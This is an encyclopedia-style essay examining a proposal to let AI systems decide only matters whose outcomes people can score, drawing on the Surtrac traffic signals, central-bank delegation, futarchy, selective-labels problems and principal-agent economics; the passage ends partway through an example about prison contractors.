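# Limiting AI decision authority to matters with verifiable outcomes

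## The proposal and the terms it needs

Limiting AI decision authority to matters with verifiable outcomes is a proposal in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Under this proposal, an AI system could settle a collective matter by itself only if people can later measure the result and check whether the decision was good. Typical candidates are scheduling shared resources and setting technical standards. People would still decide what a community should want and who should bear a burden.

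Traffic signals are a convenient first case. In June 2012 software took over the timing of nine junctions in East Liberty, a neighbourhood of Pittsburgh. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) built the system at Carnegie Mellon University and describe it in *SURTRAC*. A computer at each junction uses traffic cameras to group approaching vehicles into clusters, and treats each cluster as a job waiting for a single machine. It searches for the order of jobs that minimises total delay for all vehicles, turns that order into a schedule of green lights, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic it is about to release. It can repeat the calculation every second, and no engineer approves the changes.

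The developers tested Surtrac by driving the twelve busiest routes in the area with a GPS app on a phone. They made twelve main runs under the old timings in March 2012 and twelve under Surtrac in June. Average travel time fell by about 26 per cent and waiting time by about 41 per cent. The test was small, the developers were evaluating their own system, and they had no comparison district to show what would have happened without it. Still, anyone with a car and a phone could have repeated the test. By 2018 the system covered 50 junctions and the city had funding for 150 more, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018).

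Suppose the city, pleased with these results, let a similar system set its transport budget. The system would choose between resurfacing roads, adding a bus route and widening pavements. A change in green time shows its effect within minutes, but a bus route may take years to alter how people travel, and by then fuel prices, employers and housing will have changed too. Drivers and non-drivers would probably disagree about what counted as success. The AI might well write a better budget than the council, but the city would have no agreed way to tell.

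### Terms

*Decision authority* is the power to settle a matter so that the result binds others. Surtrac has it over a very small matter, since drivers must stop at its red lights. Google's Green Light also applies AI to signal timing but has no decision authority. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that when Vancouver joined in July 2026, the city stressed that its own staff would decide whether to adopt the program's recommendations. An ordinary signal on a timer has no decision authority either, since it only carries out a plan that an engineer chose.

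A *verifiable outcome* is a result that people outside the system can observe, score by a criterion they agreed beforehand, and attribute to the decision. Travel time through East Liberty is easy to observe and score, but changes in it are harder to attribute to Surtrac's decisions. Traffic was roughly 5 per cent heavier in June than in March, which if anything made Surtrac's task more difficult, but other differences between the two months could have raised or lowered the figures.

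The *measure* is the quantity people use to score the AI's decisions. Surtrac's scheduler minimises total vehicle delay, and the testers also reported speed, stops and emissions. They calculated the 21 per cent fall in emissions from estimated fuel consumption and took no air samples. The emissions figure was a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for something people care about but cannot observe directly.

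A *value judgment* is a choice about what matters, or how much, that evidence alone cannot settle. The instruction to minimise delay for all vehicles contains one. *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* (Simek, 2022) reports that pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh noticed they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less; the cameras mostly monitored vehicles. Better traffic data would not settle how much weight each group's delay should get. Suppose retiming a crossing saves forty drivers ten seconds each and makes ten pedestrians wait thirty seconds longer each. The drivers gain 400 seconds, the pedestrians lose 300, and the change looks worthwhile. But if the council thinks a second on a wet pavement should count one and a half times as much as a second in a car, the pedestrians' loss comes to 450 and the change fails.

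When the AI only advises, staff can still catch such a judgment after it makes a suggestion. Engineers in Manchester often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets, according to the city's transport body in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* If Green Light had held decision authority, someone would have had to write those priorities into its instructions before it started.

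Those instructions belong in a *mandate*, the written grant of authority, which specifies what the AI may decide, by what criterion, within what limits and for how long. Hardware can enforce some of the limits. In Pittsburgh, a separate signal controller kept enforcing the minimum and maximum length of each phase, and other safety rules, whatever Surtrac requested. A contract can set other limits. Vancouver's pilot runs to the end of 2027, and the city can leave on 60 days' notice. Those terms would suit a real grant of authority just as well.

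A *track record* is the scored history of a system's past decisions, which people use as evidence for or against trusting it. A system can start to build one before it has any authority. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0*, the upgraded traffic-signal software first ran "in shadow mode" at many junctions, working in the background while staff of the developers' company studied its logs, made adjustments and brought more junctions online. Shadow mode is inexpensive and safe, but the record it produces is incomplete. Because the old system still ran the lights, staff could see what the new version would have chosen but not how traffic would have responded.

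### The argument and its two versions

With these terms the central argument takes three steps.

1. People should trust a decision-maker as far as the evidence about its performance supports, and no further.
2. For an AI system that evidence is its track record, and a track record can exist only where people can score the decisions.
3. An AI's authority should therefore begin with decisions that people can score, and perhaps it should stay there.

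An AI's track record grows much faster in some jobs than in others. A traffic signal with a 90-second cycle completes 960 cycles a day, and engineers can score every one. A city passes one budget a year. Even if everyone agreed that seven of an AI's ten budgets had turned out well, the council could not rule out luck after a decade, because if each budget had an even chance of turning out well, seven or more would do so about 17 per cent of the time. Successive signal cycles resemble one another, so a day's cycles are not 960 independent tests, but engineers can still learn far more from a month of them than a council can from ten budgets.

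One objection is that nobody treats human officials this way. Voters regularly elect mayors with no record in office. But they can question a mayor before the election and remove her after it, and she has a reputation to lose. A defender of the proposal would say that for an AI system, the scored record has to replace some of the checks that elections and reputation place on a mayor. I think that reply is fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that a record is one of several grounds for authority.

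The argument comes in a temporary and a permanent version. In the temporary version, the AI starts with scoreable decisions, such as timing traffic signals, and receives wider authority once it has built a record. This needs the extra assumption that good performance on scored decisions predicts good performance on unscored ones. Wider authority would by definition cover matters that people cannot yet score, so there would be no record on those matters to justify extending it. A system that cuts waiting times has shown that it can minimise a quantity, but that is little evidence that it can choose well between a bus route and a wider pavement. Supporters can answer that measurement improves, and that the AI's authority could grow only as fast as measurement does.

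In the permanent version, the limit on AI authority never changes, so nobody has to extrapolate. But if AI systems became better than councils at writing budgets, the city would forgo the better budgets and never learn how much it had lost. Some people would accept that loss because they consider certain decisions *non-delegable*, meaning that a human must make them however well an AI would perform. This view does not depend on whether outcomes can be measured. For example, observers can often establish whether a military strike hit its intended target, but many people would still want a human to have ordered it.

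### Where the idea comes from

Much of the proposal comes from older arguments about handing decisions to experts. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, until recently vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked why Congress left interest rates to an independent body but kept taxes for itself. The usual defence of central bank independence is that monetary policy is technical, its effects arrive slowly, and the pain of fighting inflation comes well before the benefit. Blinder observes in *Is Government Too Political?* that much the same is true of tax, health and environmental policy, and suggests extending the model.

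He would leave the ends of tax policy to Congress and the means to an independent tax authority. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how to share the burden. The authority would then design the code, either under limited powers of its own or as a package for Congress to accept or reject whole, the method Congress had used to close military bases. Politicians would appoint the authority's leaders, the authority would have to publish its reasoning, and Congress must be able to take the power back.

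Blinder admits that the line is not sharp. Two members of the Fed's rate-setting committee can agree on every forecast and still vote differently because one worries more about unemployment and the other about inflation. He also concedes that unelected experts have political views that influence their decisions. *Bank on Democracy* (2020), an essay replying to him, uses his comparison to argue that if monetary policy resembles the rest of government, it should be just as subject to democratic control. The resemblance alone cannot decide between this conclusion and Blinder's.

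Blinder's model also conflicts with this proposal on time horizons. He counts a long horizon as a reason to delegate, since politicians neglect the distant future, but a long horizon also makes an outcome harder to verify. An AI that must earn trust through scored results is therefore poorly suited to decide a tax reform that takes ten years to show its effects, even though the reform is a strong candidate for Blinder's independent authority. Anyone who borrows his split between ends and means has to drop the time-horizon criterion.

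The economist Robin Hanson separates questions of value from questions of belief. In *Futarchy*, he proposes a government in which elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, and betting markets choose the policies. A proposal becomes law when a market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare. In his academic treatment, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, traders buy assets that pay out in proportion to a welfare index he calls GDP+. If officials later put the index at 0.127, each asset is worth 0.127 shares in a stock fund.

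Suppose traders value the asset at 0.130 shares if parliament adopts a rail plan and at 0.127 if it does not. If the gap is clear enough, the plan becomes law. The organisers cancel the bets that assumed rejection and return the money. After the agreed period, officials announce the index, and traders who forecast well make a profit.

Hanson says explicitly that this depends on checking results, writing in BBC Focus (2009) that citizens can keep control of national ends "if after implementing the policy we can decide how well it's worked". The structure stays the same if an AI system replaces the speculators. But the bets pay out according to the accuracy of a forecast. Officials measure welfare after the rail plan but nobody observes what it would have been without the plan, so the settled bets cannot by themselves show that the plan was the better choice. A rule that requires people to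 attribute the outcome to the decision is stricter than futarchy and would exclude many policies that futarchy would send to the market. Hanson supports his confidence in markets with cases such as racetrack odds and forecasts of printer sales, where the answer arrives soon and nobody disputes it. He describes futarchy itself as untried.

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks which decisions about governing AI people might hand to AI systems. He uses US administrative law, the body of rules that controls expert government agencies, as his model. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it can drift from its purpose. Caputo thinks people who oversee capable AI systems face the same two problems.

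Caputo draws five lessons. First, lawmakers and courts can give an expert body room to work and still restrain it, although they keep adjusting the balance. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Second, delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or autonomous weapons policy, might need human design or close human supervision. Third, procedure can partly make up for a reviewer's ignorance, since a court that cannot judge an agency's answer can still check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. Fourth, public participation brings in local knowledge and makes the result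 more legitimate. Fifth, it is sometimes right to rely on someone else's greater competence.

Caputo applies these lessons to three examples, and they fare differently under a test of verifiable outcomes.

- An AI could work out the thresholds at which a developer must run a full risk evaluation of its system. Caputo adds that an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposed threshold, in which case the AI would be giving advice.
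- An AI could allocate a company's limited resources for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. It would explain its allocations, and people would sign off on very large shifts. This is closer to real decision authority. The company can count the flaws its testers find, but not the ones they miss.
- AI companies already use automated routers to decide how much computing power a user's request receives. Caputo's concern is that access to computing may become an essential good, so that users need procedural rights. Response times are easy to score. Who deserves priority is a value judgment.

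Caputo separates bounded tasks under clear instructions from matters too important to hand over, whether or not anyone can score the result. His emphasis on procedure suggests an answer to the second step of the central argument: if people could inspect an AI's reasoning reliably, they would have evidence about decisions whose results they cannot measure. He mentions interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He calls his analysis preliminary and reports no trial of it. Measured results have the advantage of not depending on the honesty of the AI's explanation.

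Putting the proposal into practice raises three difficulties. Technical choices contain value judgments that are easy to miss, as pedestrians in East Liberty found at the kerb. The boundary of a system's authority also moves, because people who rely on the system tend to give it more to do without formally deciding to. Finally, someone has to enforce that boundary, and they need enough knowledge to notice when the system has crossed it and enough power to pull it back.

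## Testing whether a decision qualifies

A hospital or council that wants to follow the proposal can test each of its decisions against five conditions. Three come from the definition of a verifiable outcome: people agree on the criterion, the result can be observed, and the result can be attributed to the decision. The other two follow from the purpose of tracking outcomes. If the AI is deciding badly, people must be able to find out in time to correct it, and they must be able to undo its errors.

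### Five conditions

People must agree on the criterion of success before the AI starts, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can choose one that the AI happens to meet. The criterion also has to be precise enough that people can tell when the AI has failed. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, contrasts two goals that a legislature might set for a central bank. Outsiders can check whether the bank achieved an annual rate of inflation named in the law. But if the law asks for price stability and full employment "over the medium to long term", the bank can defend almost any result, and Tucker thinks such a vague goal hardly commits it to anything.

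A decision qualifies only if someone outside the system can observe its outcome. A hospital manager can check a log to see when each patient entered the operating theatre, but when an agency refuses a man a disability benefit, nobody can look up whether he was really unable to work. A reviewer can only reread his file and form a second opinion. If two trained assessors agree on 85 files out of 100, and an AI agrees with one of them on 84, the 16 disagreements are not clearly the AI's mistakes. The agency should therefore find out how often its own staff agree before it scores an AI against them.

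The outcome must arrive soon enough for people to correct the system. How soon depends on how many decisions the AI makes in the meantime, which is its rate multiplied by the delay. If a benefits office lets an AI decide 400 claims a week and learns of errors only through appeals that take a year, a fault present on the first day could affect 20,800 claims before the first appeal result comes back. If staff re-examine a random sample every two weeks, the same fault could affect 800 claims before the first check.

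People must be able to attribute the outcome to the decision, which usually requires a comparison. A city can switch between old and new traffic signal timings in randomly chosen weeks and compare the delays. The developers of the Surtrac signal system did not do this in Pittsburgh. A country with a single national limit for a pollutant has no equivalent country with a different limit to compare itself to.

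Finally, people must be able to reverse errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending one. Reversing a decision may not undo its effects. An agency can pay arrears to a woman it wrongly refused, but it cannot give back the flat she lost while she waited. Fixed limits can sometimes keep the AI away from the irreversible part of a decision, as the signal controller's did in Pittsburgh.

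### Four decisions compared

The entries below are judgments about typical cases, and a particular hospital or agency might reasonably score itself differently.

| Condition | Operating-theatre scheduling | Traffic-signal timing | Disability-benefit eligibility | Legal limit for a pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion agreed beforehand | Yes, once the hospital has weighed overruns, idle time and cancellations | Yes, once the council has weighed drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians | Partly: the law defines disability, but assessors apply it differently | No: people dispute how much cost a cut in risk justifies |
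| Outcome observable | Yes, from theatre logs | Yes for vehicles; for pedestrians only if someone counts them | Partly: a reviewer can decide the file again, but no later event settles the answer | Partly: instruments measure the air, but the illness avoided is an estimate |
| Soon enough to correct | Same day | Minutes | Weeks with sampling, longer with appeals | Years |
| Attributable | Yes, if the hospital alternates AI and staff schedules | Yes, if the city alternates timings | Yes for the award, less so for its effect on the claimant's life | Weakly: weather, industry and other rules also change |
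| Errors reversible | Mostly: staff can rebook a patient, but delay can harm an urgent one | Mostly: the next cycle can correct a delay, but not a crash | Partly: arrears do not undo hardship | Partly: officials can revise the limit, but not undo illness or wasted investment |
| Result | Qualifies for planned operations | Qualifies within fixed safety limits | Some parts qualify | Does not qualify |

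A decision that fails one condition does not qualify, however well it meets the others. Traffic engineers get feedback within minutes, but if they count only cars, they won't learn how well the AI serves pedestrians or cyclists.

Several of the entries also depend on whether someone does the work of measurement. The effects of new signal timings are attributable only if the city is willing to return to the old timings for some weeks, and a council that wants to know how long pedestrians wait must pay to count them. An institution can therefore make more of its decisions eligible by spending more on measurement. More measurement would not make the pollutant limit as a whole eligible, but some smaller tasks within it do well. For example, an AI could forecast tomorrow's pollution at each monitoring station, and anyone could check the forecast by the following evening.

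### When people see outcomes only for some choices

An earlier choice can prevent anyone from seeing an outcome that would otherwise be easy to observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The recorded outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, therefore cover only the people whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of defendants.

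Fraud investigation has the same structure. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims and its AI flags 500 as suspicious. Investigators examine only those 500 and find 100 frauds. The AI's *precision*, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 20 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of all frauds that it catches, is unknown, because nobody has examined the other 9,500 claims. If none of those is fraudulent, the AI has caught every fraud. If 1 per cent are, it has missed 95 frauds and caught about half. If 5 per cent are, it has missed 475 and caught roughly one in six.

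The agency can narrow this range by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. If it investigates 300 and finds six frauds, that suggests a fraud rate of 2 per cent among unflagged claims, about 190 missed frauds in all, and a recall of about a third. Because six is a small number, the 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from roughly 90 to 410 missed frauds. The sampling also puts 294 honest claimants through an investigation they would otherwise have avoided.

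Without such a sample, the agency cannot compare two systems either. Another AI might have flagged 300 of the same claims and 200 different ones. The agency could not tell from the old records whether that AI was better, because no one investigated those 200 claims.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction for cases where nobody can order a random sample. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Evaluators take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is known, and have the algorithm choose the 20 riskiest to detain. They then compare the failure rate among the remaining 70 with the rate among the 70 the strict judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges saw similar defendants. The method also needs variation between decision-makers, which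 an agency loses if it gives every decision to a single AI.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that ordinary statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. With the fraud claims, for instance, a correction would give extra weight to under-represented cases, but the agency has not investigated any unflagged claims. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that people hope to improve, and introduces newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tested them in a criminal justice setting.

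An agency should therefore set aside a random sample of cases before it grants an AI authority. This is unpleasant but tolerable in the fraud case. In the bail case, a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous, and few judges would agree to that.

### Other ways of sorting decisions

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) considers where AI could make government easier to understand and oversee, and where it could not. The paper divides administrative action into three types.

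- *High-volume, low-discretion adjudication* covers disability claims, licences and permits, where officials match facts to fairly fixed criteria. Caputo expects AI to help most here.
- *Technical rulemaking with complex records* covers air-quality standards and drug approvals. AI can make the scientific record cheaper to produce and easier to read, but it cannot remove the scientific uncertainty.
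- *High-salience, value-laden trade-offs* cover matters such as privacy against security in surveillance. Caputo thinks AI should only clarify the choice here, because a system that claimed to settle it would risk "values laundering", or hiding a moral choice behind an appearance of neutrality.

Disability claims come closer to qualifying under Caputo's scheme than in the table above. He treats mass adjudication as a statistical system whose error and bias rates an agency could estimate through sampling and appeals. That is a good reason to use AI in the process, but the agency can measure an error rate only if it treats some reviewer's answer as correct. Appeals also produce selective labels, because they don't reveal wrongful refusals that claimants never challenge.

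The pollutant limit shows how the types overlap. Caputo classes air-quality standards as technical rulemaking, but the tasks he lists there include deciding how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies, which is a value-laden trade-off. When US regulators recently revised their standard for fine particles, they took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number. An AI might sort and summarise those comments, and staff could check a sample of its summaries, but someone would still have to choose the number. Classifying the tasks within a decision is more useful than classifying the decision as a whole.

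Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study how people and AI agents should delegate tasks to one another. They describe a task by eleven characteristics, three of which bear directly on the qualification test. *Verifiability* is how difficult and resource-intensive it is to validate the outcome. A mathematical proof, for example, is easier to check than open-ended research. *Reversibility* is how fully someone can undo the effects. *Subjectivity* is how much success depends on preference, as in designing an attractive logo.

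These criteria are matters of degree, and a task that scores low can still be delegated under stricter conditions. Tasks that are hard to verify need a more trusted delegate or expensive oversight, and subjective tasks need a person to specify values and give repeated feedback. This approach is sensible for a company that delegates its own work, because the company bears the consequences of a poor result, such as a bad logo. A public body has reason to set minimum standards as well, because a claimant who loses her benefit did not choose the delegate.

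The scheme also has no separate entry for attribution. This hardly matters for a proof, because the proof is the outcome. With an operating theatre schedule, software can confirm in a second that no surgeon is booked in two rooms at once, but the hospital can learn whether the schedule worked only by comparing what happened with what would have happened under another one.

### Prediction and cause

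Attribution is easier for some policies than for others. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains why with two examples about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

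They write the payoff as π, the choice as X₀ and the outcome as Y. The effect of the choice on the payoff is then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the choice. It depends on the outcome Y, because an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the choice on the outcome, and estimating it requires evidence about causes. This term is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so that decision requires only a prediction. A rain dance has no direct value, so deciding whether to perform one requires only evidence about whether the dance causes rain.

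Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who dies within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Across all patients, 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth of patients the model rated riskiest, 24 per cent did. In a simulation, they gave those patients' operations to eligible people of median risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million.

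The same change would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Nearly four people would wait in pain for each futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight each group's suffering should get. The framework assumes that the decision-maker already knows the payoff function π, but in public decisions people often disagree about it. A policy problem can therefore need only prediction and still fail the condition that people agree on the criterion.

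Kleinberg and colleagues also count bail among their prediction problems, but a bail decision can prevent the prediction from being checked. A commuter can check a rain forecast whether or not she carries an umbrella, while a judge who detains a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have fled or committed a crime if released. An AI can therefore build a complete track record on problems like the umbrella decision, but its record on bail will lack outcomes for the defendants who worried judges most.

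### Lessons from unelected officials

Governments have long had to decide what to hand to unelected people, and Tucker has turned that experience into a test. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints it from his book *Unelected Power*. After wide public debate, a legislature may insulate an agency from daily politics only if seven conditions hold:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
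2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Politicians would have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. The policy instruments should work, and outside experts exist who can judge them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or materially shift political power.
6. The legislature can oversee the agency's performance and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
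7. Society can give officials the kind of esteem that ties them to the goal.

Tucker's criteria largely overlap with the five conditions, but he is stricter about the reasons for delegating. He doesn't consider expertise enough, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians (*Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, The Regulatory Review, 2018). He would insulate an agency from politicians mainly to make a commitment believable, as when a government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break its promise before an election.

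The same objection applies to AI. If an AI predicts better than officials do, they have a reason to consult it, but they can still keep the authority. The objection doesn't rule out giving an AI authority over traffic signals, because Surtrac can revise its plan every second and no engineer could review advice at that speed. The case is weaker for operating-theatre scheduling, where a hospital may need only one schedule a day and a manager could read and approve it. The five conditions establish whether people could check an AI's authority, but a hospital should also ask whether it gains anything by granting it.

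Even a numerical goal may be impossible to check. Money and Banking applies Tucker's criteria to the Federal Reserve and finds that its work on inflation is fairly easy to monitor, while its work on financial stability is much harder. Tucker would have legislators state how often they will tolerate a severe financial crisis. If they chose once in 50 years, a regulator who met the target would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting through a decade without a crisis, and one who allowed twice the risk would have a 66 per cent chance. A decade without a crisis would therefore be very weak evidence that the regulator had met the target.

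The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modelled the choice between elected and unelected decision-makers in 2004. In their model, officials know more than voters about which action is best. Some share the voters' interests and some do not, but all want to leave a good legacy and stay in office. An official who faces re-election may therefore choose the popular action even when she knows it is wrong. In the model, unelected judges do better when voters know little about an issue and when results are slow to appear.

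Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's 2007 model assumes that politicians want votes while bureaucrats want a reputation for ability. In the model, bureaucrats are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. Tucker takes his condition about esteem from this model. The condition holds that officials who care about the respect of their peers will stick to a mandate when an elected politician might abandon it.

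In both models, human officials behave well because of something they want. Maskin and Tirole can trust a judge with decisions whose results appear slowly because her wish for a good legacy guides her even when nobody is checking. Slow feedback therefore strengthens the case for an unelected judge, but it counts against an AI system, because people cannot yet assume that the system has such a wish. A public body can use the careers and reputations of the people who build and run the system, but its main safeguard is the score, which works only where outcomes are visible.

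### The non-delegable core

Some critics would deny an AI authority over certain decisions even if those decisions met every condition above. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "non-delegable core" and includes decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Its examples include welfare determinations, bail decisions and child protection referrals.

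Their argument is about who answers for a decision, and it leaves open whether people decide better than machines. An auditor can inspect an algorithm's logs and logic, but accountability as they understand it requires an agent whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They also hold that authority must run in an unbroken chain from the decision back to the people it affects, and that this chain must end in a human decision-maker. For decisions in the core, that human must take part in deciding, not just supervise from a distance or review the results later.

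On this view, a long record of success can weaken oversight, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system as it improves, and their review becomes a formality. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government gradually removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

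This argument's claim that good results alone do not give anyone the right to rule is hard to dispute. Tucker agrees that no institution should rest its legitimacy only on performance. Every policy sometimes fails, and people will tolerate the failure only if they accept the institution for some other reason. A city that lets an AI control its traffic signals because it times them well still needs a council with the authority to delegate that control.

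However, the list of core decisions is broader than Engin and colleagues can have intended. It would include traffic lights, since a red light backed by a fine exercises coercive power and a badly timed one can kill somebody, yet nobody proposes putting an official at every junction. The criteria need some threshold of seriousness, and Engin and colleagues leave it to specialists in each field to draw the boundary.

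The claim that accountability requires presence is also open to challenge, because people can authorize a rule without making each decision under it. A legislature that sets the pension age at 67 has authorized millions of payments, and no official needs to deliberate on each one. If the age is unfair, voters know to blame the legislature. Engin and colleagues describe an older arrangement in which a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under their authority, though no minister could have been present for more than a few of those decisions.

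Responsibility could be divided as in Tucker's account of central banks, where the agency answers to legislators for how well it carries out the task, and legislators answer to voters for designing and keeping the arrangement. Tucker adds that legislators must understand what they have delegated. They can explain to a voter why low inflation is good, but he doubts they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, on which most formulas for setting interest rates rely. A council could pass a similar test for traffic signals by defending an instruction to minimise waiting, with extra weight for pedestrians, even if no councillor could follow the scheduling algorithm.

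Engin and colleagues anticipate this reply and say it fails for core decisions, because nobody can specify those beforehand. When an algorithm applies a principle to circumstances its authors never imagined, they have not made that decision. Engin and colleagues also reject a second AI as overseer, because it lengthens the chain of authority without connecting it to a person.

Their answer succeeds against some delegations but not others. The pension rule leaves nothing to interpret, but a statute that defines disability in a paragraph does not settle whether a particular person with a back injury can work. Robodebt does not fit clearly into either group. It estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging a year's income, and an official who applied that method would have sent the same notices. Involving an official would have helped only if that official had been free to depart from the method.

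A benefits agency could act on both arguments by dividing the decision. The legislature would authorize an AI to grant claims that meet a list of plain medical and financial criteria, and every other claim would go to an official. The AI could not refuse anyone, so the decisions that do the most harm when wrong would stay with a person who could answer for them. The agency would have to send officials a random sample of the AI's grants, because someone who receives money by mistake has little reason to appeal.

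## Choosing the measure and finding what it misses

A decision can meet all five conditions and still be a poor one to hand to an AI, because the outcome people agreed to score may be only part of what they care about. Suppose a council needs a new school roof and lets an AI choose between two bids. Bid A costs €90,000, and its roof would later need €20,000 of repairs. Bid B costs €100,000, and its roof would need €2,000 of repairs. If the council scores the AI on price, it will pick A and appear to save €10,000. With repairs included, A costs €110,000 and B costs €102,000, so the council loses €8,000.

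The price of a contract leaves out the cost of later repairs, although it is public, immediate and easy to attribute to the choice of bid. Even if every repair fell due after five years, bid A would be the better buy only for a council that discounted future costs by more than about 12.5 per cent a year.

A longer track record makes the problem worse, because each new contract adds to the evidence in the AI's favour. After fifty such contracts, the AI has €500,000 of recorded savings, but the council is €400,000 worse off. If the council extends the AI's authority because of that record, it will give more authority to a system that is losing money.

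### When effort can move between tasks

Economists have long studied this problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes up a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills the tests covered. The paper uses a model to work out the conditions under which the opponents are right.

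1. A worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, t₁, and one it cannot, t₂. The employer benefits from both.
2. The worker's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so moving an hour from one task to the other costs nothing. People also take some pleasure in work, and up to a certain number of hours they need no extra pay to do it.
3. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured performance.
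4. If α is zero, the worker still puts in those hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks.
5. If α is above zero, an hour on t₁ earns something and an hour on t₂ earns nothing, at the same cost. The worker moves every hour to t₁.

In step 5, even a tiny reward reduces the unmeasured work to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the result to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

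The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly for the worker's effort. If the employer can measure t₁ perfectly, the best reward is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on each task, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both values are 10 and there is no displacement, the best reward is 10. It falls to 5 if each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and to zero if it displaces a whole unit. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the best reward rises to 15. These figures already assume a perfect measure of t₁, so the employer has to find out what the measured work displaces, which a better instrument would not change.

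The way firms pay people offers some support for the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which used either their own sales staff or independent agents. The best predictor of a company using its own staff was difficulty measuring what each salesperson sold.

Their analysis also supports limiting AI to verifiable matters. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, then give the first worker stronger incentives. A hospital could follow this rule by letting an AI assign operating theatres while a nurse decides how to comfort frightened patients. The decision about the roof is harder to divide, because whoever chooses the price also chooses the workmanship.

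### When a contract cannot describe quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. They focus on quality that both sides can see but no court can enforce, because nobody could describe it fully in the contract. For example, a private prison might hire cheaper guards without breaking any clause.

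In their model, a manager spends effort e on cutting costs, which saves c(e) and lowers the value of the service by b(e). Society does best when the last unit of effort saves just enough to make up for both the effort and the lost quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A contractor can make cuts without permission and keeps the savings, so he ignores b(e) and continues until c′(e) = 1, which is more cutting than is best for society.

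Suppose a prison manager can make two cuts, each taking effort worth 3. Buying food in bulk saves 10 and reduces quality by 2. Shortening the guards' training saves 10 and reduces quality by 9. Counting the effort, society gains 5 from the first and loses 2 from the second. A contractor keeps the savings, so he gains 7 from each and makes both. A government employee needs approval and receives at best half of the savings minus the loss in quality, which is 4 for the food and 0.5 for the training. He proposes only the food, because only that share exceeds his effort. But if the government could replace him and still use most of his idea, his share might fall below 3, and he would propose nothing.

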